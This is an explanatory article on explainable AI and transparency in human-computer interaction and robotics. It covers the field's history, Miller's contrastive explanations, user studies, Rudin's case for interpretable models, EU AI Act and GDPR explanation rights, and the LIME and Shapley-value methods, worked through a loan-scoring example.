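# Explainable AI and Transparency in Human-Computer Interaction, and How Robots Explain Themselves

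## What the field studies and how it developed

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most of the field uses "explanation" to mean an answer, suited to a particular audience, to a question about why a system did something. Computer scientists devise most of the methods. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers, work on how to present the explanations and run experiments to test whether they help people. Robots raise the same questions, but explaining their behavior is more complicated because they act over time and share space with people.

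A small example shows what there is to explain. Suppose a lender uses a model that computes a score for each applicant, with money in thousands:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.6 × missed payments + 0.5

The lender approves the loan if the score is zero or above. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and two missed payments. The income adds 2.0, the debt takes off 1.5 and the missed payments take off 1.2. With the constant of 0.5, the score comes to −0.2, so the lender refuses the loan.

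Several people may now want different explanations. The developer who built the model wants to know whether 0.6 per missed payment is a sensible weight or an accident of the data. The loan officer (a "domain expert" in the field's vocabulary) has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. A lay user, such as someone trying out the lender's online calculator, wants a rough idea of how it works. The applicant, who is subject to the decision, wants to know what to change or whether there are grounds for a complaint. Understanding the formula might not settle whether there are such grounds. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) cites the computer scientist Ed Felten's observation that people can know how an algorithm works and still want to know how it is consistent with a legal or moral code.

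In a user study, researchers give such people a task that involves an AI system, vary which explanation they see, if any, and record what they say and do. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one such study from the XAI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Participants played a custom minigame of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after receiving explanations of it. The researchers recorded their performance and their mental models, meaning each person's own idea of how the helper worked. Many of these models were badly wrong, and better ones were associated with better teamwork. But the round with explanations had to come after the round with the unexplained helper, so practice could account for part of any improvement unless a comparison group kept playing without explanations.

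### From MYCIN to deep learning

The idea of explainable AI is older than the term. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, chained together if-then rules from experts to identify the bacteria probably causing an infection and recommend treatment. A physician could type "Why?" when the program requested a piece of data, or "How?" to ask about a conclusion. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), the program drew its answers from the inference trace, the record of the rules that had led to the decision. Mueller and colleagues give an example from XPLAIN, a later program for treatment with the heart drug digitalis. When the program requests the patient's serum calcium, the user asks why. The program replies that the goal is to begin therapy, that one step towards it is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

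Turning a rule into English was fairly easy, since the rules had started out as experts' own statements, but they left out the reasons behind them. According to one MYCIN rule, a patient who has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The program could print the rule but contained nothing about why living there should matter. Two researchers of the time, Johanna Moore and William Swartout, called the belief that such a printout is enough the "recap as explanation" myth. They also pointed to a ranking of 15 abilities that a diagnostic system should have, in which explaining its decisions to physicians came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Several researchers concluded that poor explanations caused the medical expert systems to fail, but Mueller and colleagues also list practical reasons in MYCIN's case. There were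 no patient databases, so someone had to type in the data, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

From the mid-1980s, a second generation of systems tried to give better explanations. NEOMYCIN, a teaching system based on MYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts so that it could explain why it was following a line of questioning. Other systems kept a model of the user to avoid repeating what that user already knew. Interest in expert systems then declined, as did interest in making them explain themselves. Mueller and colleagues call the period of about two decades from the early 1990s the "Explainability Winter".

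Around 2000, researchers such as Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl were studying explanations in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, trace the term "explanation interface" to this community and take from it a list of seven goals for explanations. Two of these goals, persuasiveness (getting the user to accept a suggestion) and effectiveness (helping the user decide well), can conflict. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney that explanations can convince people to adopt a recommendation without leaving them satisfied with what they chose.

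*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent and colleagues. It caught on only with DARPA's programme, which was conceived in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021. By then machine learning had changed the problem. The numbers inside a neural network are not encoded from an expert's sentences, so they cannot be translated back into them, and often even the developers cannot tell why their system gives the output it does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions that such systems leave a user with, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?". *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) sets three tasks, which are to build more explainable models, design effective explanation interfaces, and understand the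 psychology of effective explanations. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can follow in the first place, rather than attaching explanations to opaque ones.

### Miller's account of explanation

AI researchers had mostly ignored a large literature on the psychological task. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that people who build explainable systems rely on their own intuition of what a good explanation is, a problem he called "the inmates running the asylum". He argued that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

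The most influential finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why an event happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and they often leave the foil unspoken. The refused applicant might have in mind a neighbour with the same income and debt who has never missed a payment and got the loan. The answer is then the applicant's two missed payments. If the neighbour has the same debt and the same two missed payments but earns 60, the neighbour's score is 0.8, and the answer is income. Both answers correctly explain the same decision. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper that Miller wrote with colleagues, presents this as an advantage for designers, because an explanation has to cover only the difference between two cases and can omit the other causes. However, somebody has to find out what the foil is. Miller invents a dialogue about an image classifier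 that labels a picture "spider". A user who expected "beetle" only needs to hear that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That reply doesn't help a user who was thinking of an octopus and needs to know that the system classifies only arthropods.

Explanations are also selected, in that people pick one or two causes rather than listing them all. A complete account of the refusal would include the data behind the weights, how much risk the lender accepts and the reasons the applicant missed the payments, but nobody expects to hear all that. Explanations are social too. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and fits it to what the other seems to know already. Miller adds that causes matter more than probabilities. Most applicants will find "People with two missed payments often default" a poor answer unless it comes with a reason.

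The number of citations overstates how clearly this applies to machines. People are biased in which causes they select, as Miller himself stresses, and a system that imitates them may omit causes that mattered. An explanation that named only the missed payments would leave out the debt, which lowered the applicant's score more. Mueller and colleagues also warn that most of the psychological studies used either schoolchildren or college students working on simplified problems. To connect the findings to machines, Miller relies on an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect the kind of explanations they get from other people. This is plausible, but only studies with actual systems can establish it, and those studies were slow to draw on the psychology. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a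 survey of 97 papers that evaluated explanations with people, found hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences in them.

### Where the field stands

Since then, many papers have been published under the label "human-centred explainable AI", and much of this work ends in a list of advice to designers. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) drew 330 principles from 35 papers and sorted them into 43 codes and then four broad areas. The largest area, with 137 principles, concerns the explanations themselves and the algorithms that generate them. Another 88 principles describe qualities that a human-centred system should have, such as being adaptable, traceable or appropriately simple. Only 54 deal with the human side, such as what users know and how they are prone to err, and 51 with the process of design. Seven of the 330 principles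 tell designers to test the result with users. As Hughes and colleagues point out, this is a lopsided result for a literature defined by its attention to people.

The counts show what researchers have chosen to recommend, but not what works. Two of the 35 papers supply a fifth of the principles, with 42 from a paper by Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach and 28 from another. Fifteen of the 35 papers are about healthcare. An independent second coder agreed with the sorting at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the boundaries between the codes are clearly a matter of judgement. The search stopped at November 2023, before most of the work on explanations written by language models.

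The review observes that authors often rediscover each other's advice without citing it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the field is still in its infancy. They propose to define human-centred explainable AI as a design process in which explanations emerge from the interaction between a person and a system in a particular setting. By that definition, no technique is human-centred in every setting. A system for emergencies, for instance, may have to give up some traceability to deliver its explanation in time.

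*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews what researchers have built, covering 146 papers from 2013 onwards that include a user study. Health was the most common domain, with 38 papers, followed by finance with 20. The intended users were domain experts in 48 papers, people without special expertise in 38, and AI experts in 22. In 21 papers the researchers did not specify the users, which is a problem if explanations depend on their audience as much as Miller holds. Controlled experiments were the most common type of study, with 53, followed by 28 interview studies and 18 that observed users at work. The rest included usability studies, surveys and a couple of "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system.

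### Kinds of explanation

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms. Some distinctions between them are still worth keeping.

The lender's formula is an interpretable model because a person can follow it directly and check the refusal by hand. A black box is a model whose route to a decision people cannot follow. If the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network, any explanation would probably have to be post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after the decision. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, fits a simple model to the complex model's behavior around a single case. The simple model might look just like the lender's formula, with a weight for each input, but it would only approximate how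 the network behaves near that case.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. Chromik and Butz use "fidelity" for something very close, the degree to which an explanation method accurately describes the model's behaviour. They distinguish this from the model's own accuracy and from relevancy, which is whether the output gives a particular audience any insight. All three can vary separately. An explanation can be faithful to a bad model. It can also be clear and convincing without being faithful, and the reader then has no easy way to tell. Agreement between the stand-in's outputs and the network's is evidence of faithfulness but not proof, since two models can produce the same outputs through different processes.

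A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole model. The lender's weights and threshold are a global explanation, and the sum that ended at −0.2 is a local one. Neither replaces the other. For example, an applicant who learns only that two missed payments lowered the sum by 1.2 cannot tell whether a third would lower it by another 0.6 or by ten times as much.

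The last distinction is between content and format. Content is what an explanation says, for example which inputs mattered. Format is how it appears, for example as a chart, a text or speech. Two kinds of content come up constantly. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the decision one way or the other. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. Either of them can take either of the two common formats, as the loan shows:

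| Content | As a visual display | As text |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Bars of +2.0 for income, −1.5 for debt and −1.2 for missed payments | "Your debt and missed payments outweighed your income." |
| Counterfactual | A slider for missed payments, with the verdict switching to approval at one | "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved the loan." |

"Visual" and "textual" describe an explanation's format, while "counterfactual" describes its content, so the three cannot be ranked on a single scale, although people in the field often list them together as if they were competitors. If participants in an experiment do better with a counterfactual sentence than with a bar chart of feature attributions, the cause could be the content or the format. Only a study that also tested a counterfactual chart or a written feature attribution could begin to separate the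 two. Cappuccio and colleagues count techniques and formats separately. Among techniques, feature importance (another name for feature attribution) was the most common, with 32 papers, followed by counterfactuals with 28 and Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a model's output among its inputs, with 27. Among formats, visual displays were the most common, with 76 papers, compared with 50 for text.

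### What studies measure

Whether an explanation "helped" depends on what the researchers measured, and five outcomes are common. Self-reported understanding is a participant's rating of a statement such as "I understand how the system decides". Tested understanding is how well the participant does on a task, commonly predicting what the system will do in a new case. Mueller and colleagues recommend this prediction task, together with interviews, for studying mental models. For example, an applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 30 and one missed payment scores 3.0 − 3.0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the lender refuses the loan. A participant who thinks that high earners get loans will wrongly predict approval, but may still have rated their own understanding highly.

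Self-reported trust is also a rating. Reliance is a behavior, acting on the system's output. It is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Following a wrong output is called overreliance. The fifth outcome is the accuracy of the final decision, measured as the share of cases the person gets right with the system's help.

Suppose the lender's model is right on 80 applications out of 100, and three loan officers review them all. The first follows the model every time and so gets 80 right, with 20 cases of overreliance. The second overrides it 20 times, in 10 cases where it was right and 10 where it was wrong, and also gets 80 right. The third follows it in 75 of the 80 cases where it was right and overrides it in 15 of the 20 where it was wrong, and so gets 90 right. The first two officers would look the same in a study that recorded only accuracy, and the first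 might well rank highest in a study that recorded only trust.

Researchers nevertheless measure trust most often. Cappuccio and colleagues count it 33 times in one table and in 28 papers in another, ahead of usability and satisfaction. Understandability appears 30 times, and task performance, the category closest to the accuracy of the final decision, 14 times.

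## How transparency differs from explanation

Studies of "transparency" may test different things, including what other studies call "explanations." It helps to distinguish the two terms. Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect a system's workings, state or limits, whether or not anyone interprets these for them. A lender that publishes its scoring formula has made the model transparent but hasn't yet explained to any applicant why their loan was refused. Many researchers distinguish the terms differently, though, and some don't distinguish them.

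### Competing definitions

Much of the argument about the word "transparency" comes from robotics. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanation from transparency by the questions each answers. An explanation covers what a robot is doing, how it is doing it, and why. Transparency is mostly limited to the what and the how, from which people can work out the why. The team trained a model that moves a robot arm across a board and also produces a short sentence about the next step, such as "push the green star to the centre". The sentence gives no reason for the step, but a person who knows the task can probably guess it.

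It is less clear that such a sentence lets people inspect how the robot works. Wulff and colleagues scored the sentences on their similarity to the captions in a dataset and, separately, the movements on their similarity to an expert's. In a test of whether the words or the movements should come first, the overlap in wording with the captions was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of the movements was almost unrelated to the expert's (a cosine similarity of 0.04 at best, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Such a robot could announce a sensible step and then do something else.

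Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, reviewed older meanings of "transparency" and found them too narrow. The Principles of Robotics from the EPSRC, a British research funder, only require that a robot's machine nature be transparent, so that the robot doesn't deceive vulnerable users. A manual might satisfy that requirement, provided the user finds, reads and understands it. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues used the word to mean telling users how prone to error a system is, which helped their participants judge when to rely on it. In a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, the robot alerted people when it detected that its own behavior was abnormal, which doesn't help the user if the robot fails to detect the problem.

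Theodorou and colleagues instead define transparency as a mechanism that exposes the robot's decision making while it operates. A user should be able to request accurate information about the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability, and about anything unexpected, in a form that people can understand. That last condition is hard to meet because a robot may call on the elements of its plan thousands of times a minute, which nobody can follow in raw form. Somebody has to choose a level of detail for each audience. A developer might want every action and the sensor reading that triggered it, while a casual user might want only a completion bar. Miller treated this kind of selection as part of explaining, so even a definition based on exposure includes an element of explanation. Theodorou's group, at the University of Bath, later tested a live display of a robot's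 decisions on people watching the robot.

The distinction between transparency and explanation is even less clear in situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT), a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014 for people who supervise autonomous systems. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory that operators have to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen next. As Aharony, Krakovski and Edan summarize it in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2023), the first level of information covers the agent's purpose, process and performance, the second its reasoning under the constraints it faces, and the third its predictions. A hospital delivery robot might report that it is taking the lift to ward 3 (level 1), that it chose the lift because a trolley is blocking the ramp (level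 2), and that it expects to arrive in four minutes unless the lift is busy (level 3).

The remark about the trolley answers a "why" question, so almost anyone would call it an explanation, yet in Chen's model it counts as transparency. A later scheme by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues uses plainer labels, with "what" for low transparency, "why" for medium and "what next" for high. An operator may well need all three. But if performance improves when an experimenter raises "transparency" from the lowest level to the highest, the cause could be the reasons, the forecasts or both. Only a study that adds them one at a time can show which.

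Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual characters that make themselves understood to people. In their table of titles, a form of "transparency" appears in twelve papers and a form of "explainability" in nine, with two papers using both. Others used "expressivity", "understandability" or "predictability". The papers defined these terms in nearly the same way, as a robot's ability to signal its inner workings, such as its plan or intent, to a person. The reviewers defined explainability as giving information from which an observer can infer how or why the robot behaves as it does, which is close to what Wulff and colleagues call transparency.

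Ordinary people may not separate transparency from explanation either. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems, developed with 1,223 participants and available in English, German and Italian. The researchers started with 64 statements, divided equally among explainability, legibility, predictability and a broader sense of understanding the robot. In the first experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot heading for its charging station and rated it on all the statements. An analysis of which answers went together eventually left 26 statements in three groups, which the researchers named illegibility, explainability and predictability.

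These raters recognized explanation as a part of transparency. But the researchers had written sixteen statements about explanations, so a group of explanation statements was always likely to appear. The questionnaire also measures impressions, so a robot that gave a confident but false account of itself could score well.

### Four versions of the same refusal

The loan model shows why the distinction is still worth keeping. The refused applicant had an income of 40, a debt of 15 and two missed payments, and scored 0.2 below the threshold of zero.

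Suppose the lender publishes the formula and adds nothing. A determined applicant can work out, for example, that a debt of 13 instead of 15, or an income of 44, would bring the score to exactly zero, and can check that the lender did the sum correctly. But the lender hasn't picked out any of this, and people who aren't comfortable with formulas will learn little from it. If the formula had 300 inputs instead of three, hardly anyone would learn much. The formula also doesn't show why a missed payment lowers the score by 0.6, which may be what the applicant wants to know.

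Now suppose the lender keeps the formula secret and writes, "With one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved the loan." This is a true explanation, since the score would have been 0.4. Lenders in the United States already do roughly this. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, requires them to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. They can't merely reply that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score, but they don't have to publish the model.

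The applicant can't tell what such a letter leaves out. The secret formula might have a constant of 0.8 instead of 0.5 and deduct 0.3 for living in a certain postcode. The applicant's score would still be −0.2, and the sentence about missed payments would still be true. But without the postcode deduction, the score would have been 0.1 and the lender would have approved the loan. Most applicants, and possibly a court, would want to know that.

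If a lender supplies both its scoring formula and a letter explaining the decision, the applicant gets a usable answer and can test it against the formula, including whether postcode affects the score. An applicant told only that "we are unable to offer you a loan at this time" has to guess the reason. A lender might also disclose the inputs without their weights, or open the model to an auditor but not to the public. It therefore helps to ask to whom a system is transparent, as well as for whom an explanation is meant.

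### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The letter with a hidden formula behind it is close to what Rudin objected to in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that a post hoc explanation of a black box has to be wrong some of the time. If it matched the black box in every case, it would amount to the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If a simple model used as an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the people affected don't know which group they are in.

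One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company keeps the model secret. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to its scores and reported that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar ages and records. Rudin replied that this finding described the journalists' model. If COMPAS treats age in a way that the simple model can't capture, race may look important in the simple model without playing any direct part in COMPAS. Outsiders couldn't check whether this was so because COMPAS was secret. Rudin's group had built an alternative from three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can read those rules and object to them, for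 instance to the use of sex.

Rudin also denied that accuracy generally requires a black box. When the data consist of meaningful variables such as income and debt, simple models often do about as well as complex ones after careful data preparation. Many different models usually fit the same dataset almost equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. Researchers can test whether this holds for a given problem by trying to build a simple model.

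But a lot of AI doesn't work on tables of meaningful variables. Nobody has a short list of rules that recognizes objects in camera images as well as a neural network does, so the simplest version of the argument doesn't apply to most modern robots. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples and shows those examples to the user, but much of its computation is still hard to follow. Zachary Lipton had raised another difficulty in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network, so choosing a "simple" type of model doesn't guarantee that people can understand it.

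Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like the loan, where the model has few inputs and the lender chooses to keep it secret. Since the lender could have made the model readable, it is hard to see what the applicant gains from an approximate account of it. But the argument is mainly about being able to check a decision. It does not settle whether people who can read a model use it better, and the evidence on that question is less encouraging.

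### Experiments on disclosing more

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its inputs and weights or only its prediction. Everyone got the same facts about each apartment, and the models made nearly the same predictions, so that differences in behavior would come from the display. Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

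People who could see the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely. Surprisingly, when the model was badly wrong about unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights were worse at spotting and correcting the errors than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers think the cause was information overload, which Theodorou and colleagues had warned about in robots. Participants who had weights to study may have paid less attention to the odd apartment.

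Participants' tested understanding and their overreliance on the model both increased, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that understanding a model prevents overreliance. However, most participants were online workers with no stake in the housing market and only a few minutes' practice with the model. A surveyor who used it every day might learn where its weights are misleading. The task also differed from an audit, in which an expert checks whether the weights make sense before anyone uses the model. Rudin's argument depends more on this kind of expert.

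René Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied people who did have something at stake. The 103 participants were students in an online course who graded one another's work. An algorithm then adjusted the grades for each grader's bias and accuracy. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read a short explanation of how the algorithm worked. A third got the explanation, the raw grades from their peers, and the details of the adjustment.

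Students who got about the grade they expected trusted the system equally whatever they saw. Students who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the short explanation. Adding the raw grades to the explanation removed this benefit. The explanation's effect on disappointed students fits Miller's point that people seek explanations when something differs from what they expected. The disappointed students who also saw the raw grades were not necessarily mistaken to trust the system less, because learning that peers had awarded more than the algorithm allowed gave them a reason to. Dividing the 103 participants by condition and again by disappointment also leaves few in each group, so the result is better as a warning that more detail can reduce trust than as a guide to how much detail to give.

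More disclosure has sometimes helped. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had 30 people supervise a simulated team of unmanned vehicles, with a software agent that recommended plans. The display added the levels of Chen's model step by step. Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, while workload and response times did not. The results probably differ from those of the apartment study partly because the operators saw reasons and uncertainties for the specific plan, whereas the people pricing apartments saw general weights and had to work out what those meant for an unusual apartment.

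A more recent study shows how easily other differences can confound the comparison. Aharony and colleagues defined three levels of transparency for Gymmy, a robot that leads older people through arm exercises. In a pilot, 51 engineering students had a session at each level but couldn't reliably tell the three apart, so the researchers dropped the middle one. In the main experiment, 21 residents of an independent living facility trained at both remaining levels. They rated the high level as more useful and easier to use, and had a better attitude towards it. But Gymmy also chose the number of repetitions at random at the low level and adapted it to the person's performance at the high level. The residents may have preferred the high level because the exercises were adapted to them.

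### What European law requires

In European law, transparency and explanation are largely duties owed to different people. Most obligations in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include credit assessment systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so the loan model is a realistic case. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. The other relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

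| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the person affected | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules with later dates |
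| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organization that controls the personal data, to the person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | May 2018 |

If the lender had bought its model from a software firm, Article 13 would require the firm to make the model intelligible to the lender, but not to the applicant. The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86. Under the current text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so it still applies when a loan officer signs off. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*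 (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organization that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The missed-payments letter would not meet that standard because it hides the postcode term.

The Act also requires a more limited kind of transparency, similar to the British principle about a robot's machine nature. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026). A provider can comply even if nobody knows how its chatbot works.

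The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) recently postponed the part of the Act that covers high-risk systems and contains Article 13, largely because the technical standards that companies were waiting for weren't ready. Only one of them had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers keep up to date. The amendment also moves machinery, which can include industrial robots, to its own sectoral law. The European Commission has to add matching requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to that law, and they must apply by August 2028.

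Legislators did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions of this kind began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amendment also exempts operators of systems already on the market by then, unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A loan applicant refused in late 2026 could try to rely on Article 86, but the lender could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply yet.

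The applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives a right to explanation, because it mentions an explanation only in a recital, part of the non-binding preamble, while its binding text refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, opinion had shifted towards such a right. The commentary cited the views of Priit Pikamäe, an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice.

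The court settled much of the question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet used an automated system to assess the customer's creditworthiness. The court held that the customer had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the processing isn't enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

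For the loan, that could mean an explanation such as "with a debt of 13 instead of 15, we would have approved the application". This would be true with or without the hidden postcode term, so giving only this explanation risks leaving the term hidden. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied should reveal the postcode, but the applicant can't verify that it has.

The ruling partly addresses this in its treatment of trade secrets. A company that considers its method confidential must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A country may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had done. In a disputed case, the model may therefore have to be transparent to an official so that the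 customer can get a useful explanation.

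## Visual explanations: charts, heatmaps and interactive displays

A visual explanation usually starts as a feature attribution, a list with one score for each input. A designer then chooses which scores to show, because a chart with hundreds of bars is hard to read, and turns them into lengths, colours or positions on a screen. The scores may misrepresent the model, the designer may leave out an input that mattered, and the reader may take an accurate chart to mean something it doesn't show.

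### Scoring the inputs with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the post hoc method that fits a simple model around a single case. Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a neural network. To explain the refusal, LIME makes up several thousand applicants by varying the real one's details, and runs each of them through the network. It then fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the made-up applicants who most resemble the real one. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

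Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the network's score for made-up applicant z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the real applicant grows. The designer sets σ, which controls how quickly the weight shrinks with distance, and limits how many inputs g may use. The chart's bars show the weights in g.

LIME deletes words at random from a text, instead of varying numbers, and greys out patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but the bars for one post showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. This fault wasn't visible in the accuracy figure,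 but anyone who knew that these words shouldn't matter could see it in the chart.

LIME's inventors acknowledged that the method has limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches can't reveal that, because the tone covers the whole image. If the model's behavior curves sharply even close to the case, no straight-line fit will be faithful. LIME can at least measure how well g matches the network on the made-up cases, and a designer can show users that score. The bars also depend on which cases the sampling produces. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations are therefore themselves uncertain, which an ordinary bar chart doesn't show.

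### Shapley values and the refused loan

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between the model's output for this case and its output for a typical one. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

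φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. f(S) is the output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest take typical values, so the second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which the inputs before i are exactly those in S. In effect, the formula switches the inputs from typical to actual values one at a time, in every order, and averages the change each one causes.

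For a linear model, the order doesn't matter, and the formula reduces to the input's weight times its difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 10 and one missed payment, which gives a score of 1.4.

| Input | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 40 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) | −0.5 |
| Debt | 10 | 15 | −0.10 × (15 − 10) | −0.5 |
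| Missed payments | 1 | 2 | −0.6 × (2 − 1) | −0.6 |
| Score | 1.4 | −0.2 | | −1.6 |

When inputs interact, the effect of each one depends on the order in which they are switched to their actual values. Suppose the lender also deducts 0.4 from anyone with both a debt above 12 and more than one missed payment. The refused applicant now scores −0.6. Switching debt before missed payments lowers the score by 0.5. Switching it afterwards also triggers the extra deduction, so the score falls by 0.9. Each case occurs in half of the orderings, so debt gets the average, −0.7. By the same reasoning, missed payments get −0.8, and the two inputs share the extra deduction equally.

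Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's usual weighting can violate the first or the third. With a different weighting, the same kind of fit produces Shapley values. SHAP uses this as a shortcut, because calculating them directly for 30 inputs would require going through more than a billion groups of inputs.

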